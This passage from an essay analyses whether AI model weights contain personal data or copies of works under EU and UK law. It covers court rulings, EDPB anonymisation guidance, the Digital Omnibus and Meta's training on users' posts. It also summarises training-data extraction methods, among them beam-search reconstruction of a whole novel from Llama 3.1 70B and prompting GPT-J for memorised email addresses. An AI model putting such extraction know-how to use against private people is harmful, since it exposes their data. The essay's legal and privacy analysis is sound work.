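To check that they were not counting lucky guesses, Cooper and colleagues tested the Llama models on four books published in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting the training data. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near the threshold. For one of these novels, no passage reached even a ten-trillionth of one percent. They also tested Phi 4, which had not been trained on whole copyrighted books. It reproduced only widely copied quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible and part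 of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

Finally, they tried to extract a whole book from Llama 3.1 70B. They gave it the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used beam search, which keeps the few most likely continuations at each step, without randomness. The model then continued from its own earlier output. The researchers' main intervention was to insert the next chapter heading whenever the model was about to stop. About 100 lines of ordinary code produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page novel, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. This was their extreme case, and they do not present it as typical of the other books.

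A model does in a sense generate its output anew, as Hamburg had argued, but the prompt supplied only six tokens of the novel, so the rest must have come from the weights. The experiment also weakens Hamburg's claim that extraction takes disproportionate effort, at least for someone who has the weights and a text to compare the output with.

### From famous books to a private person

Unlike Mia's web page, Harry Potter is quoted on many websites, so many of its passages appear repeatedly in training data drawn from a large part of the web. Cooper and colleagues suspected that popular books would be more heavily memorised for this reason, and the quotations that Phi 4 reproduced fit that explanation. The researchers also mention that removing duplicates from the training data affects how much a model memorises.

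A web page that appears once or twice in the training data is more like the obscure books, most of which left little that anyone could extract. Mia's page probably left even less. The 0.6 percent average for Books3 is a rough guide at best, because it includes the bestsellers and covers books rather than web pages. It also counts only exact wording. If the model repeats the claim that Mia Müller is a liar in different words, the test misses it, although her complaint would be the same.

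Her sentence is also short enough for a model to produce by chance. Putting other names in front of "hat gelogen" would help check this. If the model is just as likely to produce the sentence with Eva Schmidt's name, the result is no evidence that it has memorised anything about Mia. A longer passage from the page, with her employer and her town, would be a better test.

Researchers have measured the extraction of personal data directly, mostly by looking for contact details, which computers can easily recognise. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment on GPT-J, the open model that Nolte and colleagues edited. The researchers prompted it 5,000 times with an email header whose sender, recipient and subject lines were blank. On average over three runs, the replies contained 374 different email addresses from the model's training data, which included emails from the American energy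 company Enron.

The prompts named nobody, so this is the kind of unintended disclosure that the EDPB's second condition for anonymity covers. The researchers counted only addresses they found in the training data, because a model will readily invent plausible email addresses. Even a real address may be a guess if the prompt contains the person's name and employer. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) proposes a way to control for such cues. A blank header contains far fewer of them. But a work address can appear in many of a company's emails, so the Enron result is not evidence about people mentioned only once.

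*Leak It* (2026) comes closer to what Mia needs, because it records for each document whether the model reproduces it. The researchers experimented on Pythia and OLMo, two open models with public training data, and used a filter to pick out passages containing identifying information. They deliberately did not search for any particular person. They recommend removing duplicates and using differential privacy with separate accounting for each document, and they note that the same procedure can be used for an attack or an audit.

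*Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (October 2026) examines whether personal information is protected when the prompt is in a different language from the one in which the model learned it. The study covers email addresses, phone numbers and Twitter handles in open-weight models, and cautions against applying its leakage rates to health, financial or official identity data without a separate test. The same caution seems right for a false accusation, which has no fixed format and which a filter would not find.

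On this evidence, the model has most likely kept nothing that anyone could extract word for word about a private person who appears on one or two pages, but this can't safely be assumed in an individual case. Cooper and colleagues think class actions are a poor fit for claims about memorisation, because memorisation differs from book to book and model to model. An erasure request has the same problem on a smaller scale. If Mia supplies the page, the developer can calculate p for its sentences in one pass through the model, then repeat the calculation with longer introductions and other names.

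### The Munich ruling on song lyrics

GEMA, the German society that manages rights in musical works, sued two companies in the OpenAI group over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* names "Atemlos", "Männer" and "Über den Wolken" among them. GEMA argued that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics and that ChatGPT would reproduce them almost verbatim in response to simple questions.

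On 11 November 2025, Munich Regional Court I largely agreed. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, it held that memorisation in the model is an act of reproduction under copyright law, and that delivering the lyrics to a user is another. It did not matter that nobody could read the lyrics directly from the weights. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a description of the memorised tokens' probabilities as "often close to 100%". Cooper and colleagues multiply probabilities of this kind, although OpenAI has not published the weights of either model.

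OpenAI relied on the text and data mining exception, which permits some copying for automated analysis. The court accepted that the exception covers copies made while assembling training data, but refused to extend it to the memorised lyrics, because a song that remains in the finished model no longer serves the purpose of analysis.

The legal objection to this is that OpenAI never set out to store songs. Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that by treating incidental memorisation as infringing reproduction, the court stretched the term too far and undermined the purpose of the exception. His objection would be strong if the court had treated every trace of a work as a copy, but it is harder to sustain for lyrics that the model reproduces almost in full when a user asks for them, whatever the developer intended.

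Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, and upheld GEMA's claims for information and damages. OpenAI's appeal to the Higher Regional Court in Munich was still pending at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de about another GEMA victory, over the music generator Suno. The Suno judgment was not final either.

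### The London ruling on photographs

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, in the English High Court. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. Its remaining copyright claim concerned the model's weights, which Stability had made available for download in the United Kingdom. The case is therefore closer to an open-weight release than GEMA's is.

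Under UK law, a company infringes copyright if it imports or distributes an "article" that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. According to the University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026), the judge, Joanna Smith, was willing to treat intangible weights as an article but not as an infringing copy. Adde (2026) writes in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that, on the evidence, the weights had never contained or stored Getty's photographs. Sidley's *The UK’s First Copyright vs. AI Decision* summarises the next legal step, that using infringing copies to make something does not make the product an infringing copy.

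According to an expert report quoted in the judgment, an image generator of this kind learns "the statistics of patterns" associated with the concepts in its text labels (reproduced in Creative Bloq's *Is the Getty vs Stability AI ruling the final blow to artists?*). Hamburg and the Danish authority describe language models in much the same way. This is an accurate description of training, but it doesn't establish whether a model has also memorised a particular work.

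The judge did find a limited infringement of Getty's trade marks, because some of the generated images carried its watermarks. This fits the pattern in the book experiments, since the watermark appears on many pictures and a model therefore has far more chances to learn it than to learn any single photograph.

Getty obtained permission to appeal in December 2025. It argues that an "infringing copy" need not involve an actual copy, and the judge acknowledged that the point could have far-reaching effects for AI models and other software. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, published in the week of the hearing, reported that the case was due before the Court of Appeal in 2026. If Getty wins on that argument, Stability could be liable even if its weights contain no photographs, so the ruling would add little to what is known about the contents of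 model weights.

Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* describes a sharp contrast between the two rulings. The rulings do differ in law, but much of the difference is factual. GEMA could show that songs came out nearly word for word, whereas the High Court found no photographs in the weights before it. The book experiments show that both findings can be true of the same model. An English judge with evidence that Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce a novel might well take a different view from the judge in Getty's case.

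The EU's Court of Justice could settle the question for the member states, but may not do so soon. The Munich court saw no need to refer GEMA's case to it, according to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025). A Hungarian court did refer a dispute between the web publisher Like Company and Google. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose opinion does not bind the Court, advised it to declare the questions about training inadmissible. The CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) explains that there was no evidence that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. Szpunar's *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) also discusses the trained model itself, in a part headed "hypothetical". If the Court follows his advice on admissibility, it will not need to decide that part.

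### Copies of works and information about people

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something. Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025), drawing on the court's press release, reports that the outputs in the Munich case mattered because they reproduced original elements of the lyrics. Data protection law covers information that relates to an identifiable person, however it is worded. Donald Trump's date of birth is personal data, but copyright doesn't protect it. "Mia Müller has lied" is probably too short and plain to qualify for copyright either.

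A model could therefore be free of infringing copies and still contain personal data. The London ruling does not help a developer who receives an erasure request, except perhaps as evidence about how one image generator works. Equally, if a model has memorised "Über den Wolken", a song about flying, a supervisory authority cannot infer from this whether the model has also memorised facts about private people.

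The Munich judgment is useful here mainly for its finding that particular training text can be present in a model's weights, even though it is spread across numbers that no one can read. The EDPB took the same view of personal data in its opinion, while Hamburg's 2024 paper depended on denying it. A supervisory authority doesn't have to follow a copyright court, but if the finding survives the appeal, a developer would find it awkward to argue that its model can contain song lyrics but not personal data such as an address.

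GEMA also brought a claim closer to Mia's, that ChatGPT had violated general personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the wrong people or presenting them as the originals. The court dismissed this claim, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). General personality rights come from German civil law, and the dismissal does not decide what the GDPR requires when a model makes a false statement about someone.

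Several other points in the rulings have no direct counterpart in data protection law. The text and data mining exception covers only copyright, so a developer that satisfies it still needs a legal basis under the GDPR to process any personal data in the text. Getty's training claim failed because Getty could not show that the training took place in the UK, whereas the GDPR can also apply to developers outside the EU.

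The Munich order applies to a company that has not published its weights. An equivalent order against Meta would not cover other people's copies of Llama 3.1 70B. Cooper and colleagues counted 105,029 downloads of the model from Hugging Face in May 2025 alone. They point out that a US court could treat each download as distributing a copy of Harry Potter, and could order infringing copies destroyed. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a company in Germany that stores the file may itself be making a copy. The rights holder would then have a claim against that company too, but would first have to identify it.

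## Anonymity judged by who holds the data

In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that the same information may be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another that cannot identify the people concerned. A developer could use this to argue that a model is anonymous for those who download it. The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 leave little room for that argument when the weights are public, because the developer then has to consider everyone who might obtain them, including experts. EU governments want to change the GDPR, through a package called the Digital Omnibus, to make it easier to train AI on personal data.

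### Coded comments from a bank's shareholders

After Banco Popular Español failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors. It invited them to comment and, according to SCL's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* reports that the SRB had replaced the names with random codes that only it could link back to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters about Deloitte. The EU's General Court annulled that decision in 2023, and the Court of Justice set the annulment aside on 4 September 2025.

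Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) reports that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions. Whether they were also personal data for Deloitte depended on whether Deloitte could reasonably identify the authors. But the SRB had to name Deloitte as a recipient even if Deloitte could identify nobody, because the duty to tell people who will receive their data applies when an organisation collects the data, and at that point the SRB knew who everyone was.

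Mia's case differs because no one keeps a separate key. If a model outputs "Mia Müller has lied", her name comes with the statement, and a downloader might lack only a prompt that produces it. The ruling on the duty to inform may be more useful to her. By the same reasoning, a developer that must erase her data could not avoid notifying recipients under Article 19 by arguing that the weights are anonymous for them. This inference is not safe, because the Court was dealing with data that the SRB had collected directly from the people concerned, while a developer that copies a web page collects nothing from Mia herself.

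### The two questions

The EDPB sets out how to apply the ruling in *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that it adopted on 7 July for public consultation. The draft mentions AI models only briefly and does not discuss open weights, so most of what it implies for them is inference, and the final version may differ. It also gives no guidance on laws that require erasure. Its test for anonymity has two questions:

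1. Does the information relate to a natural person?
2. Is that person identified or identifiable?

If the answer to either is no, the information is anonymous. The answers can vary from one holder to another.

On the first question, the EDPB gives an example that also undermines the Danish authority's comparison between a model and a statistical report. A company publishes the total annual salary of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report says that it has six engineers and that the five in one team earn €480,000 in total. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. Aggregate figures can therefore relate to one person if a technique exists for extracting her information from them. The EDPB describes attacks that extract data from supposedly anonymous AI models as more sophisticated techniques of this kind.

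### Whose abilities count

The second question depends on who is trying to identify the person. The EDPB cites *OC v Commission*, in which the Court of Justice had to decide whether a press release contained personal data. Press releases are meant for journalists, including investigative journalists, who are better at research than the average person, so the Court had to judge the text at least from their viewpoint.

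The EDPB does not extend this example to AI models, but its reasoning seems to apply to them. Publishing a model's weights makes them available to professional extraction researchers, so those researchers' abilities should count in judging anonymity. The right benchmark would then be a group like Cooper and colleagues, who rebuilt a whole novel from a model's weights. This benchmark is stricter than the British "motivated intruder" test, which assumes average skills. The difference may shrink, since the EDPB notes that most known techniques already run on ordinary hardware and expects AI agents to make them even cheaper.

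People without technical skills can also matter because of what they know. The EDPB's list of possible identifiers includes colleagues, neighbours, unethical companies and foreign intelligence agencies, although not all are relevant in every case. In one of its examples, a research institute that keeps a table of patient data on a secure server can disregard the patients' friends and relatives because they are very unlikely ever to receive the table. An open-weight developer presumably could not disregard people like Mia's neighbour, who can download the model, knows where she works, and has a good idea of which prompts to try.

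Under Rosenthal's approach, a developer could argue that nobody would try to extract a private person's data, because the approach depends on what a model's users are likely to ask. But the EDPB warns against relying on a lack of motivation, which is hard to prove and may change, and notes that people can also identify someone by accident. It does allow the developer to weigh the value of the information against the effort of getting it. That could help the developer if extraction took weeks of expert work, but not if typing Mia's name were enough.

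Legal prohibitions help only somewhat to establish anonymity. The EDPB generally assumes that people obey the law, unless evidence shows a concrete risk that they will not, for example because nobody enforces the ban. A ban in a contract does not count as a legal prohibition, but it can support technical measures if it is reliable, verifiable and enforceable. A licence that forbids extraction from open weights would probably be neither verifiable nor enforceable, because the developer does not know who has the file.

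The rule on transferring data is probably the most important one for published weights. If an organisation cannot identify anyone itself but is reasonably likely to transfer the data to someone who may be able to, the draft relies on *EDPS v SRB* to treat the data as personal for that transfer and for the recipient's later processing. The data also become indirectly personal for the organisation that transfers them. A developer that publishes weights is certain to transfer them, so it could hardly defend itself by saying that its own staff cannot extract anything.

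A company that downloads the model and keeps it on its own servers has a better argument for anonymity, because it can limit who receives the file. It would still have to take into account the experts it could hire to re-identify people. In another of the EDPB's examples, a business partner cannot re-identify people itself but could easily pay someone who can, and the EDPB treats paying that person as a means reasonably likely to be used.

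Anonymous data also become personal again if new techniques make identification likely enough, and the controller is accountable for what it does with them from then on. The EDPB recommends periodic checks, which could lead the developer of a published model to stop distributing it.

Taking an expert's viewpoint determines how hard the developer has to look for Mia's sentence in the weights. It does not make the weights any more likely to contain the sentence, and an expert will find no trace of her page if it left none in the model.

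### Two ways to carry out the assessment

Under what the EDPB calls the contextual approach, the organisation assesses each likely recipient separately, considering their knowledge, money and access to other data. This follows the legal standard closely but is complicated, and the organisation may wrongly conclude that data are anonymous because it overlooked what someone could do. Under the simplified approach, the organisation ignores differences between recipients and asks whether anyone could identify a person from the data. It may then treat anonymous data as personal, which is safer than treating personal data as anonymous.

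An organisation can also start with the simplified approach and turn to the contextual one only if it finds a technique that works. The simplified approach is voluntary and does not replace the legal standard, so Mia could not prove that a model contains personal data just by showing that it fails the simplified test.

The two approaches should usually give the same result for published weights, though this is again an inference. The contextual approach helps an organisation that can restrict access to the data or to other information needed for identification. An open-weight developer no longer controls the weights. It may still keep the training data secret, but that offers little protection if the original web page is still online.

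### Isolation, linkage and inference

Both approaches use the same three criteria. The EDPB uses "record" to mean everything in the data known to relate to the same person.

- **No record isolation:** the data contain no unique combination of attributes that relates to a single person. On a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, the only person doing both is unique.
- **No linkage:** nobody can connect a record to information about the same person from another source.
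- **No inference:** nobody can draw a conclusion from the data that is both "specific" and "meaningful".

If the data meet all three, the organisation can safely treat them as anonymous. Otherwise, it has to examine further whether anyone could be identified.

The isolation and linkage criteria suit tables, in which each person has a row. Weights have no rows, so it is unclear what a record in them would be. If a model consistently connected Mia's name with her employer, her town and the accusation, one could argue that it fails both criteria, but this stretches the definitions. The inference criterion fits much better, and the EDPB itself applies it to AI models. It describes someone prompting a model with information they already have in order to obtain new information about a particular person, and the model fails if the result is meaningful.

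An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must also be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, rely on the data being tested, and not be obtainable from general knowledge or data about the general population. The EDPB's example is "Green is a popular colour". One could infer from this statement that Connor likes green, but only because many people do, so it is not Connor's personal data. A model might likewise guess that Mia Müller speaks German because most people with such names do. An accusation from a web page about her is different because no general fact about people with her name supports it.

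To check whether an inference relies on a person's data, the EDPB suggests tracing how it arises or, if that is impossible, making a comparison. The comparison applies the same process to the original dataset and to that dataset without Mia's records, then tests the results. If the process is training, the results are the published model and a model trained without her page. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the published model completes her sentence with a probability of 20 percent and the other model does so with a probability of 0.01 percent. The published model's answer then clearly relies on her page. If both probabilities were 0.01 percent, it would not.

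Retraining a large model for one complaint is hardly realistic. Trying the prompt with other women's names, or on a similar model trained without the page, is much easier but less conclusive. If neither tracing nor comparison is possible, the EDPB lets an organisation rely on a presumption that the inference did not use the person's data. The organisation must first demonstrate that general knowledge would have been enough to make the inference, and others can still rebut the presumption. Demonstrating this seems achievable for Mia's native language but very difficult for an accusation against a private person.

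Another example gives developers some support. Someone uses a large organisation's data to estimate every employee's salary, but gets only one right and cannot tell which. The data do not fail the inference criterion, because nobody can rely on any of the estimates. A model that invents accusations against anyone whose name a user types might pass for the same reason, even if one accusation happens to match a training page. Accuracy here presumably means matching the training data, because if it meant truth, a model could repeat a published lie about Mia without failing.

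Under the draft, a dataset that mixes personal and anonymous data falls under the GDPR as a whole unless its parts are handled separately. Nobody can reliably divide a model's weights into the part about Mia and the rest, so one reliable extraction of her data would probably make the whole file personal data. This agrees with the EDPB's 2024 test for anonymous models.

### What the Commission proposed

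The European Commission presented the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Its narrower definition of personal data would have let a developer argue that its weights were not personal data for the developer itself, even if people who downloaded them could identify someone. If an authority had agreed, Mia could not have demanded erasure from the developer, although she might still have had a claim against a company that could identify her. The developer's argument would have weakened once she sent the developer the web page and a working prompt.

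The EDPB and the EDPS objected in a joint opinion that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not" (quoted in IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*). White reports that the head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. Member states had opposed the change since February 2026.

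The Commission also proposed a new Article 88c, which would have recognised legitimate interests as a legal basis for developing and operating AI. Whether legitimate interests cover AI training is legally contested. Article 88c would have made it harder for Mia to seek erasure on the ground that training on her data was unlawful. In exchange, it offered people an unconditional right to object. Mia would not have had to give reasons, and the developer could not have refused by claiming compelling grounds to continue.

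### What the Council agreed

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, changed its mind about the AI provision within months. In April 2026 it explicitly opposed Article 88c, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Industry groups complained in IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that a mention in a recital was no substitute for a binding article. By late September, a leaked draft contained a new Article 88bis. In *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), ETUCE, a federation of education unions, urged governments to reject the new article, but they approved it on 21 October as part of their negotiating position.

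According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), Article 88bis again lets developers rely on legitimate interests without asking for consent. It requires safeguards and applies the Article 21 right to object whatever the legal basis. For Mia, this is the same right that exists now, so she must give reasons and the developer may try to override them. If she succeeds, she has a ground for erasure, but only against the controller that received her objection. She would have to object separately to every other company running the model.

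The Council kept the definition of personal data but added Article 25a on pseudonymised data, in which codes or similar substitutes replace names. Such data would not be personal for a third party that cannot identify the people. If that party passes the data to someone who can, it would be processing personal data again. A developer that buys coded records for training might benefit from this, but much less if its model memorised the records and it published the weights, because some recipients might be able to identify the people.

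The text is stricter on sensitive data, such as health information. Developers may have such data in their training sets only incidentally and must delete any they find. If deletion is technically impossible, they must keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A page about Mia's illness would count as sensitive, though the accusation against her normally would not. A company running a hosted chatbot could comply with an output filter. A developer that cannot remove information about the illness from its weights would apparently have to keep them private, since publishing them would give the data to third parties. This is an inference from Cornelißen's summary of the rule, but such a requirement would be a serious obstacle to open-weight release.

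### The dispute over Article 88bis

The privacy organisation noyb calls the article a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. In *AI* (2026), noyb argues that companies' commercial interests would now generally override people's rights, even for data posted decades ago and for people who were never the company's customers. It also dismisses the safeguards as references to duties that would apply anyway.

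Ireland, which holds the Council's presidency, defends the package as simplification. White quotes Ireland's minister for European affairs, Thomas Byrne, as saying it would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". Ireland's foreign minister, Helen McEntee, promised to maintain "high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights". The Council says the AI provisions clarify the legal basis and the need for safeguards.

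Neither minister's remark answers noyb's objection. Cornelißen partly answers it by pointing out that a company relying on legitimate interests must still weigh them against those of the people affected. If courts read Article 88bis that way, noyb's claim that AI processing would automatically be lawful is too strong. But noyb is largely right about the safeguards, because a developer that trains on web pages under legitimate interests already has to respect objections under Article 21. The new wording would mainly help people whose data a company uses on another basis, such as a contract.

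Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but noyb lists Germany among the supporters of the AI provision. The two accounts may be compatible, because Germany's reported complaints concerned other matters, such as trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment.

Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has a position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June 2026 that largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards for people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments. By noyb's count, the centre-right EPP group alone had proposed 248 that would weaken privacy, as cited in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask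 wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027.

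## Meta's use of European users' posts to train its models

Article 88bis would put into legislation what a German court has already allowed. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne let Meta train AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU without their consent, on the basis of legitimate interests. The judges accepted that Meta could delete data from a trained model only to a limited extent. They expected the information to fade if Meta left it out of later training, but later training cannot change copies of a model that people have already downloaded. It is unclear whether Meta has published any model trained on these posts.

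### The first plan and the second

Meta told its lead EU regulator, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, about its plans in March 2024. *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (Fratta, 2024), a statement from Meta, explained that the company wanted to use public posts, comments, photos and captions for the general-purpose model "that we release openly". Meta said that if people submitted an objection form before Llama training began, it would keep their data out of that round and all later ones.

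noyb complained to 11 national regulators in June 2024. In the HmbBfDI's *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (2024), the Hamburg Commissioner (HmbBfDI is the German abbreviation) urged users to object before 26 June, because nobody could simply reverse the training afterwards. Meta paused in mid-June at the Irish regulator's request. The dispute also led the regulator to request the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024.

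Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), published on 14 April, announced a second attempt to train on European users' posts. Meta would use adults' public posts and comments, and people's questions to its chatbot, Meta AI. It said it would exclude private messages with friends and family and data from under-18s' accounts, and promised a form for objecting "at any time". Meta also wrote that the EDPB had "affirmed that our original approach met our legal obligations". This overstates the EDPB's opinion, which gave authorities general criteria and did not rule on Meta's plans.

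Training was to start on 27 May. Six days earlier, Ireland's Data Protection Commission published its *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), which listed improvements Meta had made, including a simpler objection form, longer notice, partial de-identification of the data and output filters. The regulator asked Meta to report by October on how well these measures worked. The statement does not cover what Meta would have to do if someone asked for erasure after training.

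### Objecting before training and asking for erasure afterwards

Suppose Mia Müller has a Facebook account and once mentioned her employer and home town in a public post. If she objects on 20 May 2025, Meta can find the post through her account and leave it out of the training data, so it never affects the model's weights. She doesn't have to prove that a model has memorised anything, and people who download the model don't have to delete anything. Article 21 would require her to give reasons, but Meta made that field on its form optional.

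If Mia objects on 20 June, the same form only keeps her post out of future training. According to the HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), the objection cannot undo past training, because current technology cannot remove the data's influence from a model. For the existing model, Mia needs the right to erasure, but it is difficult to find her data in the weights, remove it and reach everyone who holds a copy of the model.

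Forbrukerrådet (2025), the Norwegian Consumer Council, rightly protested that a deadline of 27 May contradicts Article 21, which lets people object at any time. Meta's form stayed open after that date, but an objection could then achieve much less. Euronews (2025) reported that regulators in Belgium, the Netherlands and Hamburg had told users to object if they did not want Meta to use their public data.

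*Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* (2025), from Malta's regulator, the IDPC, describes training data as "irrevocably embedded" in a model and warns of a possible conflict with Article 17, the right to erasure. The Hamburg Commissioner used almost the same words. They are hard to reconcile with Hamburg's 2024 claim that language models store no personal data, though data can influence a model without remaining in it as information about someone. The extraction experiments also don't support the claim that every post is "irrevocably embedded".

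### noyb's letter

noyb announced on 14 May 2025 that it had sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop before a possible lawsuit. It wanted Meta to ask for consent, and accused the company of restricting the right to object to people who used it before training began. noyb also doubted that Meta could honour requests for erasure or correction. Since anyone can download Llama, Meta could "hardly call back or update a model once it is published".

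According to noyb, a court injunction would require Meta to delete any illegally trained AI system, and the entire model if Meta had mixed EU data with other data. Training always mixes data this way, so the demand amounts to deleting the whole model. Under the EDPB's opinion, an authority could order that deletion only if it was proportionate.

noyb's other threat was money. At €500 for each of roughly 400 million European users, it calculated, damages could reach about €200 billion. That figure assumes that every user could show harm and would claim.

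### The ruling in Cologne

The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state, applied on 12 May for an interim ban on Meta training its models with public posts. It argued that Meta had not shown it needed the posts, and that it could instead use anonymised or synthetic data or people's chats with its AI. It also objected that the posts would include sensitive data. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne heard the case on 22 May and rejected the application the next day. Because the proceedings were urgent, the judges only had to decide which facts were more likely than not.

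The judges concluded that Meta's interest in training outweighed the users' interests. The posts were already public and search engines could find them. Users could make them private or object, and the judges considered about six weeks enough time to decide. They doubted that people had expected AI training when they posted before 26 June 2024, but thought the chance to object made up for this.

The court wrote that the limited possibility of deleting data from a trained AI clearly called the central right to erasure into question. Meta had told the judges at the hearing that it would stop using such data in future training. The court reasoned that the information would then "fade", which at least reduced the danger of irreversible harm. According to the judgment, the consumer association did not dispute this in any detail.

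To keep its promise, Meta could train its next model from scratch without Mia's post. It could also continue training the existing model on other text, which may overwrite what the model learned from her post, but someone would have to test how much. Either way, Meta can replace the older weights only in its own services, so the court's argument is reasonable for a hosted chatbot but fails for a published model.

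The court recognised that an unforeseeable number of people would be able to use the AI. It also recorded the Hamburg Commissioner's view that users might expect a company to improve its existing services, but not to develop standalone models open to everyone. In *AI hot mess*, the law professor Pesch (2025) objects that the judgment never mentions Llama, even though the hearing had made clear that Meta would train it. Pesch thinks it very likely that someone will extract personal data from Llama, whereas a social media feature such as transcription might not allow this. The judges did consider one use, the chat assistant that Meta wanted to build, but that is considerably easier to correct than a published file.

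They also declined to weigh most harms that the finished AI might cause, because these were not yet foreseeable and people could bring separate claims over them. If the model's weights are published, this postpones the question until the person has lost the most effective remedy.

### People who appear in other people's posts

If Mia has never had a Facebook account and "Mia Müller has lied" is somebody else's public comment, Meta's main objection forms do not cover it, because they apply to the objector's own account. The HmbBfDI advised people in this position to ask the account holder to object or delete the content, but this is unlikely to help if the account holder is the accuser. The court noted that nobody can object on behalf of an institution's account either. If a school posts a photo of its pupils, only the school can keep it out of the training data, by making it private or removing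 it.

Having an account would not solve the problem. Pesch reports that, according to Meta's information page, the company may still use data about people who have objected if the data appear in other users' public posts.

People without accounts have a separate form, which asks for more details and supporting documents. It covers data that Meta takes from the public web or licenses from other companies. In 2024 the HmbBfDI pointed out that Meta might already have trained on such data, so these people could only object afterwards. Nothing suggests that the form would keep the comment about Mia out of training.

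The court admitted that people in Mia's position had no way to prevent the use of their data, but still found in Meta's favour. It relied partly on Meta's stated plan to de-identify the data by filtering out details such as names, phone numbers and account numbers. If the filter caught "Mia Müller", the training data would contain only the claim that somebody had lied. But nobody claimed this made the data fully anonymous.

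The judges also thought a detail that appeared only once would probably get lost in the mass of data. This is consistent with the evidence on obscure books, but it is less reassuring about a rumour that hundreds of people repost.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing sensitive data, such as a comment on someone's illness, unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interests are not on the list. The Cologne court held that, for sensitive data about third parties in users' posts, the prohibition took effect here only once the person concerned asked for their data to be removed from the post or the training dataset. It took this idea from a 2019 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about search engines. But a search engine can drop a link whenever someone complains, and the Cologne court had acknowledged that Meta could not do the equivalent with a trained model. The person would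 also have to learn of the comment before the model was trained on it.

### Which models learned from the posts

In April 2025, the HmbBfDI stated that Meta had not yet trained its AI on European users' Facebook and Instagram data. Meta began that training on 27 May, after it had released Llama 4 in April. Therefore, nothing that researchers extracted from Llama 3.1 can have come from that training. Llama 4 and earlier models may still contain information about Europeans from other sources, including web pages that had copied their posts.

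It is less clear whether Meta then published a model trained on the posts. Its 2024 plan was for an openly released model, but its 2025 announcement did not name one. The Hamburg Commissioner listed Llama as one purpose of the training, and Pesch, citing two people who attended the Cologne hearing, reports that Meta's plans for Llama came up there. In September 2025, Meta's page on objections still described many of its models as available through an "open platform". This evidence makes publication plausible but does not identify a published model trained on the posts. noyb's warning about recalling models is sound, but what it warns of may not have happened with this dataset.

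That uncertainty is a problem for anyone who missed the deadline. Mia can't test a model for her data, or ask for it to be erased, until she knows which model to ask about.

### Proceedings after Cologne

The Hamburg Commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, told the Cologne court that he would start an urgent procedure against Meta, according to Pesch's sources. He dropped the plan after the ruling, preferring a consistent European approach. heise online's *Urgent decision* explains that the ruling is final only in the interim proceedings, and that the parties could still bring full proceedings. Fuchs told Computer Weekly that full proceedings might end differently.

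SOMI, a Dutch consumer foundation, then asked the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein to stop the training, which had already begun. The court dismissed the application on 12 August 2025 because SOMI had known of Meta's plans since April and had waited too long. Tar (2025) reports in *Meta sees German injunction bid over AI training rejected in privacy case* that, according to court documents, the training probably violated EU privacy law. This conflicts with the Cologne court's assessment, but the disagreement was left unresolved because the court dismissed the application for lack of urgency. Pesch finds it odd to refuse an injunction against a continuing violation because the applicant could have sued before it started.

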